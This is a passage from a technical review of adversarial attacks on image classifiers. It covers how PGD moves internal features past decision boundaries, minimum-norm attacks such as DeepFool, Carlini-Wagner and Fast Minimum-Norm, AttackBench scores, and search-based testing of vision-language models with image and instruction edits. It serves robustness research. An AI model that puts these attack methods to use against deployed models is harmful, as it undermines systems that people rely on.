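‖Δh‖₂ ≥ m / ‖w_B − w_A‖₂

With more than two classes, the minimum for any flip is the smallest of these values over all the other classes. The closest class in feature space may not be the runner-up, because a class with a lower score can have a longer difference vector.

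In *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) divide this minimum by the largest factor by which the network stretches small input changes anywhere within the budget. This gives a lower bound on the size of an edit that can flip the prediction, so a tiny edit can succeed only if the network stretches it a lot. For example, if a flip requires 2 units of feature movement and the network stretches changes by at most 100, no edit shorter than 0.02 in L2 can flip the prediction.

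Their experiments support this account. They added a training penalty on the stretch factors of the hidden layers but left out the last layer. In a small MNIST network, this increased the distance to the nearest input that flips the prediction more than penalising every layer did, and it reduced accuracy less.

### Movement along and across the difference vector

Any feature movement splits into a part along the difference vector and a part perpendicular to it. Only the part along the vector changes the margin between A and B. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) points out that an attacker who could edit the features directly would never need the perpendicular part.

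PGD can only change pixels, and each pixel affects many features. A pixel change that raises B's score also shifts features that do not affect the choice between A and B. The loss does not penalise these shifts, so PGD does nothing to cancel them.

An invented example with two classes, A and B, shows how much the two parts can add. The margin is 4 in favour of A and the difference vector has length 2, so moving 2 units along the vector is enough for a flip. PGD run to its full budget moves the representation 9 units along the vector and 12 units across it, for a total of √(9² + 12²) = 15 units. The 9 units along the vector change the margin by 2 × 9 = 18, from 4 in favour of A to 14 in favour of B.

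| Invented example | Along | Across | Total movement | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 for A |
| Smallest possible flip | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| PGD, stopped at the boundary | 2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 0 |
| PGD, full budget | 9 | 12 | 15 | 14 for B |

The third row assumes that the representation travels in a straight line, in which case PGD has moved it only 3.3 units when the prediction changes and moves it the remaining 11.7 units afterwards. In real networks the path bends, but perhaps not by much in the direction that matters. Roth and colleagues followed straight lines in the input space from original images toward successful edits. Over the relevant range, the representation moved along the difference vector at a nearly constant rate.

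### Overshoot

The movement after the flip is overshoot, caused by the shape of the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the loss for class A is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin in favour of A and is negative once the model predicts B. In the invented example, the loss is 0.02 at the start, 0.69 at the boundary and 14 at the end, so about 95% of the increase comes after the prediction changes.

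The loss also rises faster as the margin shrinks. Each unit of margin lost adds about 0.02 to the loss at the starting point, 0.5 at the boundary and almost 1 far beyond it.

Unlike an untargeted search, a targeted search lowers the loss for B, which flattens out once B is well ahead. At a margin of 14, the slope of that loss is less than one millionth. The L∞ version of PGD still takes steps of the same size until the gradient rounds to zero, because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Both searches slow down mainly because more and more pixels reach the edge of the perturbation budget.

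Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, noticed the effects of overshoot during adversarial training. They trained an eight-layer network on two classes of CIFAR-10 and compared two versions of PGD, one that always took 20 steps and one that stopped as soon as the prediction changed. In two-dimensional plots of the seventh layer's outputs, the two classes were heavily mixed after 20 steps but mostly separate with early stopping. The plots don't show distances in the full feature space, but the two searches differed only in when they stopped. Some later attacks, such as *PGD-Imp* (2024), also stop at the flip to keep the edit hard to see.

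Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, measured where the overshoot leads. They kept training networks long after the training error reached zero. At that stage, the representations of each class cluster tightly around the class average, and the averages are as far apart as possible. With ten classes, any two averages point in directions about 96° apart.

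Su and colleagues then ran ten steps of PGD at 8/255 on the CIFAR-10 training images. The features moved well past the decision boundary. Averaged over the images that the network now assigned to a given wrong class, the representation pointed in almost the same direction as the average for real images of that class. They call this "cluster leaping". They found it surprising for untargeted attacks, which only push the input away from its true class and could have moved the features anywhere else. The attacked representations still varied more in length and were more scattered than those of real images.

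The features move far because of the edit's direction rather than its size, which is consistent with the earlier calculations for linear scores. Random Gaussian noise with the same variance barely disturbed the clusters.

### How layers amplify a small change

The contrast between small edits and large feature movements is partly due to researchers often stating budgets in L∞ but measuring feature distances in L2. The rest arises because the model's layers amplify the change.

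*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives a bound on how much a change can grow in networks that use ReLU, an operation that replaces negative values with zero. The change after a layer is at most the change before it times the largest singular value of the layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Ten layers that can each double a change could together multiply it by up to 1,024.

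An edit comes close to this limit only if the change reaching each layer lies near the direction that layer stretches most. Random noise spreads over all directions, so little of it lies near these. PGD follows a gradient computed through every layer's weights, which moves the edit towards directions where small changes to the input have a large effect on the score.

This amplification occurs even without training. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that, for convolutional networks with random weights, an adversarial edit exists at an L2 distance on the order of ‖x‖/√d from an input x with d values, and that a single gradient step can find it. For an image with 150,528 values, that distance is about 0.3% of the image's L2 norm, up to a constant factor.

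But training can reduce the amplification. In Su and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, the features of attacked training images stayed around the same class averages as those of clean ones, though they were more spread out. TRADES, a related training method, produced robust networks without tight clusters, so robustness does not depend on them.

### A few large jumps

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025, since revised) tested whether the effect of a change to the input grows smoothly from layer to layer, as it would if every layer amplified it equally. They used four convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13) on each of three datasets. They made altered versions of each image using four attacks and three harmless transformations (random crops, horizontal flips and random noise).

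At each stage of the network, the researchers squared the distance between the original and altered representations and divided it by the number of values in the representation. They then divided this figure by the previous stage's figure to get an amplification factor. For each pair of stages, they set a reference level at the average factor for the harmless transformations plus three standard deviations.

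The attacked images exceeded the reference level somewhere in the network 87.51% of the time, compared with 3.57% for the harmless alterations. The rate was 99.9% for PGD, 93.9% for a single sign step, 79.8% for AutoAttack and 76.4% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Carlini-Wagner penalises the size of the edit as it searches, so its lower rate fits the overshoot explanation. For an attacked image, the largest factor made up an average of 70% of the sum of all the factors.

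| Dataset and networks | Attacked images above the reference level | Largest factor's share of the sum | Most common place of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all four | 90–98% | 63–90% | last representation to class scores |
| CIFAR-100, all four | 82–84% | 51–80% | into the last convolutional block |
| ImageNet, ResNets | 85–86% | 71–76% | into the last convolutional block |
| ImageNet, VGGs | 82–84% | 53–78% | input to first block |

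The location of the jump depends on the network and the data. On CIFAR-10 it is usually at the final linear layer. We would expect this if PGD had aligned the features with the difference vectors between classes, because the last layer turns movement in those directions into large changes in score. In the VGG networks on ImageNet, the largest jump is at the first block.

The 70% figure needs care because Yun and colleagues add the layers' amplification factors, although amplification multiplies from layer to layer. If three layers amplify a change by factors of 100, 10 and 10, the first accounts for 83% of the sum but only half of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. Yun and colleagues also report this share only for attacked images, so it does not show that harmless changes grow more evenly.

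The choice of reference also matters. In a related test, Yun and colleagues combined the largest factor with a measure of output instability and set an alarm threshold using random noise alone. The alarm then went off for 66% of harmless random crops. They describe the pattern as a hypothesis that depends on the setting rather than a universal property.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) counts active features instead of measuring distances. It uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. In a ResNet18, PGD images activated 1.1 to 1.4 times as many features as clean images in the early and middle layers, but 2.8 times as many in the last group of layers. A single sign step made almost no difference in that last group (1.02 times). The increase under PGD is hard to explain if the movement runs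 only along one difference vector. It fits better with a movement that has a large component across that vector.

*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) makes a similar layer-by-layer measurement in language models, using random corruption such as typos instead of PGD. It compares the clean and corrupted hidden states at each layer, and distinguishes cases where the difference spikes early and later layers suppress it from cases where it builds up towards the end. The paper also copies the clean hidden state into the corrupted run at a single layer and checks whether the right answer returns, because the layer where the features move most may not be the one that causes the error.

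### Reading the layers with probes

Distances measure only how far the features have moved. To test whether an attacked image's original class is still recognisable at a given layer, researchers can use a linear probe, which is a linear classifier they train on that layer's activity while leaving the network unchanged.

A rule that assigns each representation to the nearest class average is one such classifier, because its boundary between any two classes is flat. Su and colleagues applied it to networks whose own accuracy PGD had reduced to 0%. In the early layers, it classified about 40% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Those layers still held information about the true class, and the later layers moved the representation away from that class.

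In an older study, *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019) found a steady decline. They gave each MNIST digit the class of its nearest neighbour among clean training images, using the features of one VGG16 layer at a time. The attacks had a budget of 0.3.

| Features used | No edit | One sign step | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
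| Layer 4 | 95.5% | 69.2% | not reported |
| Layer 7 | 98.9% | 44.5% | 18.5% |
| Layer 10 | 98.2% | 26.4% | 7.6% |
| Layer 13 | 96.8% | 23.3% | 4.8% |
| Network's own prediction | 99.5% | 19.9% | 3.9% |

This gradual decline is consistent with the sudden jumps that Yun and colleagues found. The table counts how many images are nearer to a wrong class, not how far each one has moved. If every image jumps once but different images jump at different layers, the average still falls smoothly.

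Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, tested whether a network's features for attacked images still resemble those for real data. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the clean features of several layers. A large reconstruction error means that a representation lies away from the region of clean ones. As they strengthened the attack, the reconstruction error grew more than the movement within that region did. This difference was clearest in the last layers for PGD, but it already appeared after the first block for a single sign step.

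A representation can point in the direction of the wrong class and still have an unusual length or an unusual combination of other features, so Wójcik and colleagues' result need not conflict with the large shift towards another class's average. Su and colleagues observed such variation in length.

Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*, compared adversarial edits with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. They attacked a VGG-16 network with DLFuzz, which tries to activate many neurons while changing the prediction. For each layer, they drew heatmaps of the image regions that mattered to the output. The adversarial edits changed the heatmaps more than the noise did, especially at the start of the fourth and fifth blocks. Some edits misled the network even though few or no layers deviated more than was typical under noise.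 Heatmaps show where the network's evidence comes from, so they are only indirect evidence of how far its features moved.

### Making one image's features imitate another's

All of these attacks target the class scores, and the features move as a by-product. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, targeted the features directly, using the attack described earlier that pulls one image's features towards another's. They paired each source image with an unrelated guide image and chose a layer at which to match their features. Their search did not use the class label, and they usually limited the edit to 10/255 in L∞.

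Sabour and colleagues edited a source image so that its representation inside the network CaffeNet moved toward that of a guide image. For 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures, CaffeNet never gave the edited image the source's class, and in 95 cases it gave it the guide's. The edited image's representation was often closer to the guide's than that of any other real image. With pixel changes limited to 10/255 of the full range, the edits cut the distance between the two representations to within 12% of its original value in a late layer, but only to 66% in an early layer.

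| Remaining distance to the guide at 10/255 | Trained network | Random weights | Random orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer (Conv2) | 66% | 81% | 78% |
| Late layer (FC7) | 12% | 26% | 12% |

The columns for random weights show that the attack also works on an untrained network, a result that preceded the proof by Daniely and Mehalel. The linear account explains the attack poorly. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image, the resulting edits never got closer than 80% of the original distance, so recomputing the gradient at each step evidently matters a great deal.

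By two statistical tests, the features of these imitations were typical of real images near the guide. Ordinary adversarial edits, which aimed only at a wrong label, had less typical features. Where the features end up therefore depends on the search objective, not just on whether the prediction flips.

The attack also shows that movement in a model's features reflects how that model responds to an edit, not whether the picture's content has changed. CaffeNet's late layers could represent an edited picture of a car almost identically to a picture of a dog, yet people saw only the car. When Sabour and colleagues ran the edited images through other networks, those networks misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually not as the guide's class.

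The same caution applies to probes. Suppose an edit changes a model's prediction from "lemon" to "tomato", and a probe for round shapes starts to respond in the last layers. The edit has moved the features that the probe reads without making the lemon any rounder.

### Is a large movement simply what a flip is?

One could object that large feature movements need no special explanation. The model computes its prediction from the features, so a changed prediction must come from changed features.

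The lower bound supports this in part, since a flip requires the features to move somewhat, and in certain networks a lot. When each class has collapsed into a tight cluster and the weight vectors line up with the class averages, the bound is half the distance between two averages. Images within a class have nearly the same features in such a network, so any flip moves an image's features far more than they differ from those of other images in its class.

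But the bound also shows how much of the movement was unnecessary. A representation that moves to the average of the wrong class has moved twice as far as it needed to. In the invented example, the flip needed only 2 of the 15 units of movement. An image that starts close to the decision boundary needs hardly any movement to flip, in any network.

Experiments also show that conspicuous features are a usual side effect of PGD, but that a flip does not require them. Zhang and colleagues obtained flips with much less mixing of the features just by stopping PGD earlier. Yun and colleagues gave PGD a second objective, which was to keep down the score of a detector for unusual feature patterns. With the detector set to flag 5% of harmless images, more than three quarters of the attacked images both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. The two objectives did conflict, since in a test on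 1,000 images, the gradient for changing the prediction and the gradient for keeping the intermediate features inconspicuous pointed in opposing directions 99.8% of the time. The detector does not measure distance from the original features, so the rate of escape doesn't show how much less the features moved.

The actual movement divided by the minimum is more useful than the raw distance because it doesn't depend on the scale of the features. In the invented example, this ratio is 7.5. Multiplying all the features by ten and dividing the last layer's weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but makes every feature distance ten times as large. The minimum also grows tenfold, so the ratio stays at 7.5.

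The ratio of total movement to the minimum still depends on the scale of features that the last layer ignores. If the 12 units of movement across the difference vector come from such features, multiplying only those features by ten also leaves the predictions unchanged, but it raises the total movement from 15 to about 120 and the ratio from 7.5 to 60. The movement along the vector remains 4.5 times the minimum. Comparing movement across the vector between two models therefore requires a reference distance from real images, such as the usual distance between members of the same class in each model.

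## How is the smallest prediction-changing edit found?

PGD takes a perturbation budget as given and looks for the edit within it that raises the loss most. A minimum-norm attack instead requires a changed prediction and looks for the shortest edit that produces one. With x for the input and δ for the edit, the two problems are:

- **Fixed budget:** maximise L(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- **Minimum norm:** minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the model predicting a different class at x + δ.

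Fixed-budget and minimum-norm searches both keep every pixel between 0 and 1. For each image, a fixed-budget search shows whether it found an edit within the budget that changes the prediction, while a minimum-norm search gives the length of the shortest such edit it found. Minimum-norm searches also try not to go further past the decision boundary than necessary, because that would make the edit longer.

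The minimum-norm problem is harder to solve. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attack software, notes that gradient descent cannot handle the problem's constraint directly. The predicted class jumps from one value to another, so it has no useful derivative. The methods below all use the class scores instead, which change smoothly.

### DeepFool

For a linear classifier with two classes, where the sign of f(x) = w · x + b decides the class, the nearest boundary point lies straight along w. The distance and the edit are

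distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂ and δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

This formula gives the distance of 0.126 in the earlier two-feature example. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply it to deep networks by repeating it:

1. For every class k other than the original class o, compute the gap between the two scores and the difference between their gradients.
2. Estimate the distance to that class's boundary as |f_k − f_o| / ‖∇f_k − ∇f_o‖₂.
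3. Pick the class with the smallest estimate and move exactly that far along the gradient difference.
4. Repeat until the prediction changes, then lengthen the whole edit by 2% so that it ends past the boundary and not on it.

In the cat, dog and fox example, the score for "cat" is 0.9 above "dog" and 3.6 above "fox". If the corresponding gradient differences have lengths 0.3 and 2, the estimated distances to the decision boundaries are 3.0 for "dog" and 1.8 for "fox". DeepFool therefore moves the input toward "fox", even though "fox" has the lowest score. The L∞ version divides the score gap by the L1 norm of the gradient difference and changes every pixel value by the same amount.

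On two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, DeepFool's edits were on average 0.27% and 0.19% as long as the image itself, while a single sign step needed edits of 3.5% and 4.7%. The comparison favours DeepFool because it uses L2 lengths, whereas the sign step is designed for L∞, and because the sign step used one ε for all images, large enough to flip 90% of them. Szegedy and colleagues' search also minimises L2 length. On one CIFAR-10 network, its edits were 2.4% as long as the image, compared with 2.3% for DeepFool, but it took over 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool.

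DeepFool stops when it first crosses the decision boundary and doesn't search along the boundary for a closer point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore miss the shortest edit.

### Carlini and Wagner's penalty

Carlini and Wagner's attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), puts both aims into one sum:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ)

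where h is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the target class, but never less than −κ. With "dog" as the target, h starts at 0.9 and falls to 0 when "dog" draws level with "cat". If κ is 0, h stays at 0 from there on, so a deeper flip earns nothing and only the length term still pulls on the edit. A larger κ asks for a flip with a margin of κ.

The attack writes each pixel as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any v, so the pixel needs no clipping. It also computes its loss from the raw class scores instead of using cross-entropy. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) credits the use of raw scores for the attack's success against defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped earlier attacks.

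The constant c sets how much weight the sum gives to lowering h relative to keeping the edit short. Suppose the margin is 0.9 and falls by 0.3 for each unit of distance, so the boundary is 3 units away. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives a distance of 0.15c, up to the boundary. With c at 10, the edit stops halfway and doesn't flip the prediction, and with c at 20 it just reaches the boundary. In a deep network, a very large c is also a problem, because the length term then has little influence and the edit can end up longer than necessary.

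The right c differs from image to image, so the attack has to run several times on each one. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020), for example, tried ten values of c per image with 500 iterations. *Feature Squeezing* describes versions of the attack for other norms. The L∞ version gradually lowers a limit on the change until it finds no more solutions, and the L0 version freezes the least important pixels until the attack fails.

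### The Fast Minimum-Norm attack

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, keep PGD's step and projection but let the budget move. Their attack lowers the margin between the original class and its strongest rival. Each iteration adjusts the budget and then the edit:

1. If the search has not found a flip yet, set ε to the length of the current edit plus the estimated distance still to go, which is the margin divided by the size of its gradient.
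2. If the current point is a flip, store the edit if it is the shortest so far. Then shrink ε by a factor of 1 − γ, or to the shortest stored length if that is smaller.
3. If the current point is not a flip but an earlier one was, increase ε by a factor of 1 + γ.
4. Take a gradient step of length α that lowers the margin, project the edit back to size ε, and clip the pixels.

Both γ and α shrink over the run. Suppose the attack finds a flip at a length of 2.00 while γ is 0.05. The budget drops to 1.90, and the projection may pull the point back to the original class. If it does, the budget rises to 1.995, or slightly less if γ has shrunk. As the point keeps crossing the boundary, the gradient steps also move it along the boundary towards places closer to the image, which DeepFool does not do. The attack returns the shortest flip it has stored.

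The same procedure works for the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms, with a different projection for each. It can also start from a point between the original image and a real image of another class, found by a ten-step binary search along the line between them.

A fixed-budget attack can also find the smallest prediction-changing edit if it runs at several budgets. Cinà and colleagues start PGD at 1/255 in L∞, then double the budget after each failure and halve it after each success until they have both a failure and a success. The remaining runs narrow the gap by binary search. If PGD fails at 2/255 and succeeds at 4/255, the next run uses 3/255.

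### Why every distance is an upper bound

Like PGD, a minimum-norm search can miss flips, so the length of the shortest edit it finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum. A deep network's decision boundary is curved, so the search can settle at a point that is closer to the image than the boundary points around it but not the closest overall.

The size of the smallest edit found also depends on the attack's settings. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) makes the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule of the Fast Minimum-Norm attack interchangeable, and tunes them for each model to minimise the median edit length. The tuned attack found smaller edits on 12 adversarially robust models. The models had not changed, so the earlier, larger distances were due to a weakness in the search.

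Each attack can only overestimate the length of the smallest prediction-changing edit, so attacks can be combined by keeping the shortest edit that any of them found for each image. Running more attacks or more steps can only lower this estimate or leave it unchanged.

### From distances to a curve

A single run that finds a distance d for each image gives the robust accuracy at every budget ε. This accuracy is the share of images with d > ε, with d set to 0 for images the model already gets wrong. Plotting it against ε gives the robustness–perturbation curve.

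Suppose the distance to the smallest prediction-changing edit is 1, 1, 6 and 6 on four images for model A, and 3 on all four for model B. At a budget of 2, A keeps 50% of its predictions and B keeps 100%. At a budget of 4, A still keeps 50% and B keeps none, so which model looks more stable depends on the budget. The area under the curve of predictions kept against budget equals the average distance, which is 3.5 for A and 3 for B. This average does not depend on a chosen budget, but it doesn't show that half of A's predictions flip at a distance of only 1.

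### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine models, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The implementations came from six software libraries and from the attacks' inventors. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, forward and backward combined. Fixed-budget attacks used the doubling and halving search within the same limit.

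The yardstick is an imaginary best attack that has, for every image, the shortest edit found by any of the implementations. Let A* be the area under its curve, ε₀ the budget at which that curve reaches zero, ρ the accuracy on unedited images, and A the area for the attack under test. Then

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

An attack that always matches the best one scores 100%, and one that finds no flips up to ε₀ scores 0%. With ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 2, A* = 0.5 and A = 0.8, the score is 1.0/1.3, or 77%.

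The table gives L2 scores on CIFAR-10 for one implementation of each attack. The last column averages all five models.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Network that masks gradients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 0.9% | 40.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.0% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| Fast Minimum-Norm | 97.5% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| AutoPGD with budget search | 97.9% | 92.8% | 92.9% |

DeepFool's edits are far from minimal even on the ordinary network. The network in the middle column uses the defence by Xiao et al. on which FAB found no prediction-changing edits in Croce and Hein's evaluation. FAB scores 1.4% on this network in AttackBench. Like DeepFool, FAB uses a linear estimate of the boundary's location, which is useless if the scores change abruptly from point to point.

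AutoPGD did well although Croce and Hein designed it for a fixed budget. Its targeted version ranked first for L∞, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, and nearly all rescaled the gradient so that its length did not determine the step length.

The software made as much difference as the method. For L∞ on ImageNet, AutoPGD scored 97% in one library and 39.1% in its original code. Cinà and colleagues observed that the library used the DLR loss by default and the original used cross-entropy. A published distance therefore means little without the name of the implementation and its settings. The scores also compare attacks only with others in the same pool, so even 100% would only mean that none of the others had found a shorter edit.

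### Adversarial Frontiers

In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues applied the same score to combinations of attacks. Their pool has seven minimum-norm attacks, including a version of AutoPGD whose budget adapts during the run. They tested 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each.

A greedy procedure builds each combination by repeatedly adding the attack, restart or target class that improves optimality most per extra pass through the model. Scionis and colleagues chose the combinations using 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. With 12,000 passes per image, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 models for L1, on 12 for L2 and on 10 for L∞. AutoAttack does not produce distances, so they estimated its curve by running it at about ten budgets and interpolating.

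At the single budget that AutoAttack normally uses, the results were closer. Across the 13 models, the combination lowered robust accuracy more than AutoAttack did, by an average of 1.5 percentage points for L2 and 0.6 for L1, but AutoAttack lowered it by 0.2 more for L∞. The L2 gap was much larger on some ImageNet models. On one, AutoAttack left a robust accuracy of 20.3% and the combination left 15.5%, so AutoAttack missed flips on about one image in twenty.

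To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each model's curve by the area for an imaginary best model, which has the largest distance that any of the models achieved on each image. This ranking can differ from the ranking at a single budget. On CIFAR-10, the model labelled C19 keeps 70.3% of its predictions at the standard L2 budget of 0.5, while C9 keeps 58.9%. Their curves cross at a larger budget, and C9 scores slightly higher over the whole range, at 60.4% against 59.5%.

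Scionis and colleagues also report that 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models move by at least five places in the L2 ranking as the budget varies. The ranking is probably more stable than that, because nearly every model has an accuracy close to zero at very large budgets, and with 1,000 images a difference of one or two points may be chance.

They also suggest a way to save computation. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, they reject the new model, since further passes can only lower its curve. But the established model's curve is also an upper bound that a stronger attack might lower further, so the comparison holds only for this set of attacks.

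### How the norm changes the verdict

An edit with an L∞ size of ε can have an L2 length of up to ε√n, where n is the number of pixel values. If PGD changes every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by its full budget of 8/255, the edit's L2 length is 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2. The table compares such full-budget edits with published minimum distances.

| Image size | L2 length of a full 8/255 edit | Minimum L2 distances found |
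|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, colour | 1.7 | 0.42 on average (a CIFAR-10 classifier, 2020) |
| 224 × 224, colour | 12.2 | about 0.5 (CaffeNet) and 0.4 (GoogLeNet), 2015 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 12.2 | at most 3.0 for 97–99% of images (four adversarially trained ImageNet models, 2026) |

The first row's distance comes from *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm*, which used the Carlini-Wagner attack. The second row's distance is a rough estimate, converted from DeepFool's percentages by assuming a typical pixel value of about 0.5. For those two networks, an edit that counts as small in L∞ is more than twenty times as long as the edit needed to flip the prediction.

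Most of this gap arises because an edit of 8/255 is far larger than it needs to be to change an undefended network's prediction. The shape of the edit matters much less. For a linear score whose weights follow a bell curve, the smallest L∞ edit is only about 1.25 times as long in L2 as the smallest L2 edit.

The shape matters more on the CIFAR-10 classifier. Its average minimum L2 edit is a quarter as long in L2 distance as a full 8/255 edit, but it changes at least one pixel value by 0.04, or about 10/255. A search with an L∞ budget of 8/255 would therefore exclude it.

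Scionis and colleagues' results show the same effect in the four adversarially trained ImageNet models. The models still classify 27–40% of the images correctly at an L∞ budget of 4/255, which allows L2 lengths of up to 6.1, but only 1–3% at an L2 budget of 3.0. The L∞ limit rules out the concentrated changes that an L2 search can make, and these models had also been trained against L∞ edits.

Model rankings also change with the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranks first for L∞ ranks 16th of 20 for L2, and a model trained on L1 edits ranks third for L2 but 16th for L∞.

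### Edit size in vision-language models

Edit size can also show which kind of input a model is sensitive to. In *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) tested four models that take an image and a written instruction. The models had to draw boxes around named objects.

Their search uses an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. It combines visible image changes (such as blur, fog, noise and missing patches) with changes to the instruction (such as misspellings, synonyms and irrelevant text). It aims to reduce the overlap between the model's boxes and the correct ones, the pixel change, and the distance between the old and new instructions in a separate text encoder. It stops early once all three fall below set thresholds. It runs with image edits only, with text edits only, and with both.

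The table shows the results for photographs of a single object. The failure rates include poor boxes, missing boxes and unreadable answers. Text change is an edit distance from 0 to 1.

| Model | Failures, image edits | Failures, text edits | Failures, both | Text change, text edits | Text change, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 6% | 94% | 93% | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| InternVL3.5 | 78% | 91% | 97% | 0.25 | 0.14 |
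| Nemotron3 | 21% | 100% | 84% | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Kimi-VL | 85% | 92% | 92% | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Editing both the image and the text did not reliably cause more failures than editing the text alone, but the failures required smaller text changes. This difference in size was statistically significant in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and scene type, and failure rates alone would not show it. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 also respond very differently to image edits, even though InternVL3.5 builds on a language model from the Qwen3 family.

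These sizes can be larger than the minimum distances defined earlier, because the search may stop as soon as an edit is small enough. The threshold for images is loose, allowing a root-mean-square pixel change of 0.1, which on a 224 by 224 image is an L2 length of about 39. Image and text changes are also measured in different units, so the table's finding that Qwen3-VL is more sensitive to text than to images applies only to these kinds of edits and these limits.

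Kimi-VL's failures were mostly answers in the wrong format, and the table reports text changes only for runs that returned valid boxes. Each model's results cover only the images on which it succeeded before any editing, so the four models were tested on different sets of images.

Weissl and colleagues checked whether people could still do the task with the edited inputs. Participants found the inputs clear enough in 60–76% of assessments, depending on the model. In those cases, their boxes overlapped the correct ones by 0.47 to 0.54 on average, compared with 0.01 to 0.24 for the models' boxes. Many failures therefore came from inputs that people could still use, but participants often disagreed about which inputs were clear.

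### The nearest boundary point may look like nothing new

A minimum-norm search minimizes the size of an edit, regardless of whether the edit is meaningful. Turning a picture of one object into a convincing picture of another usually requires large changes to many pixels. If a smaller edit also flips the prediction, a good search will find that one instead, so improving the search can make its edits less meaningful.

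*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* illustrates this by editing handwritten digits so that a classifier reads each one as each of the nine others. Almost all of the edited images look the same as the original digit. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) measured how far Carlini-Wagner edits move an image from the set of realistic images. It used artificial images of letters, for which this set is known exactly, and handwritten characters, for which it had to be approximated. The edited images left the set in both cases. The length of such an edit measures how close the boundary is in the chosen norm, but a "2" edited to be classified as a "7" still looks like a 2.

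## How is a change in meaning measured?

A good measure of semantic drift would stay low when an edit only adds faint noise and rise when the picture's content changes. No existing measure does this reliably. Some compare the edited image with the original, others compare it with a set of real images, and one uses the tested classifier's own scores, but each rates some edits more favorably than it should.

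### Why pixel distance fails

If a picture consists of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel changes every value by the full range. That is the largest distance possible in any norm, but a viewer sees the same stripes. Drawing a thin pair of glasses on a face changes far fewer pixels but adds something new.

Pixel distance is also hard to interpret when the content is supposed to change. Sanchez and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation*, point out that changing an image's class can alter its whole structure. A large pixel distance then doesn't show whether other properties, such as the slant of a handwritten digit, stayed the same.

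Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues ran into this problem in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) when they tested how well three types of image generator reproduce photographs of faces with no edit requested. The table gives the average distance between each photograph and its copy.

| Generator | Pixel distance (L1) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | 127.8 | 0.295 |
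| Hierarchical VAE | 129.4 | 0.063 |
| Generative adversarial network (GAN) | 115.3 | 0.290 |

The pixel distances are similar, and the GAN's is slightly better, even though its copies visibly altered the faces and backgrounds. The hierarchical VAE scores far better on LPIPS, and Melistas and colleagues reached the same conclusion by looking at the pictures.

### LPIPS

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) is a distance despite its name, so a score of 0 means that two images are identical. It runs both images through a trained network, such as VGG-16, and compares their activations at several layers. At each position in the image, it scales both sets of activations to a standard length and squares the differences between them. It then adds these up, weighting each feature according to human judgements of which distorted patches look most like an original.

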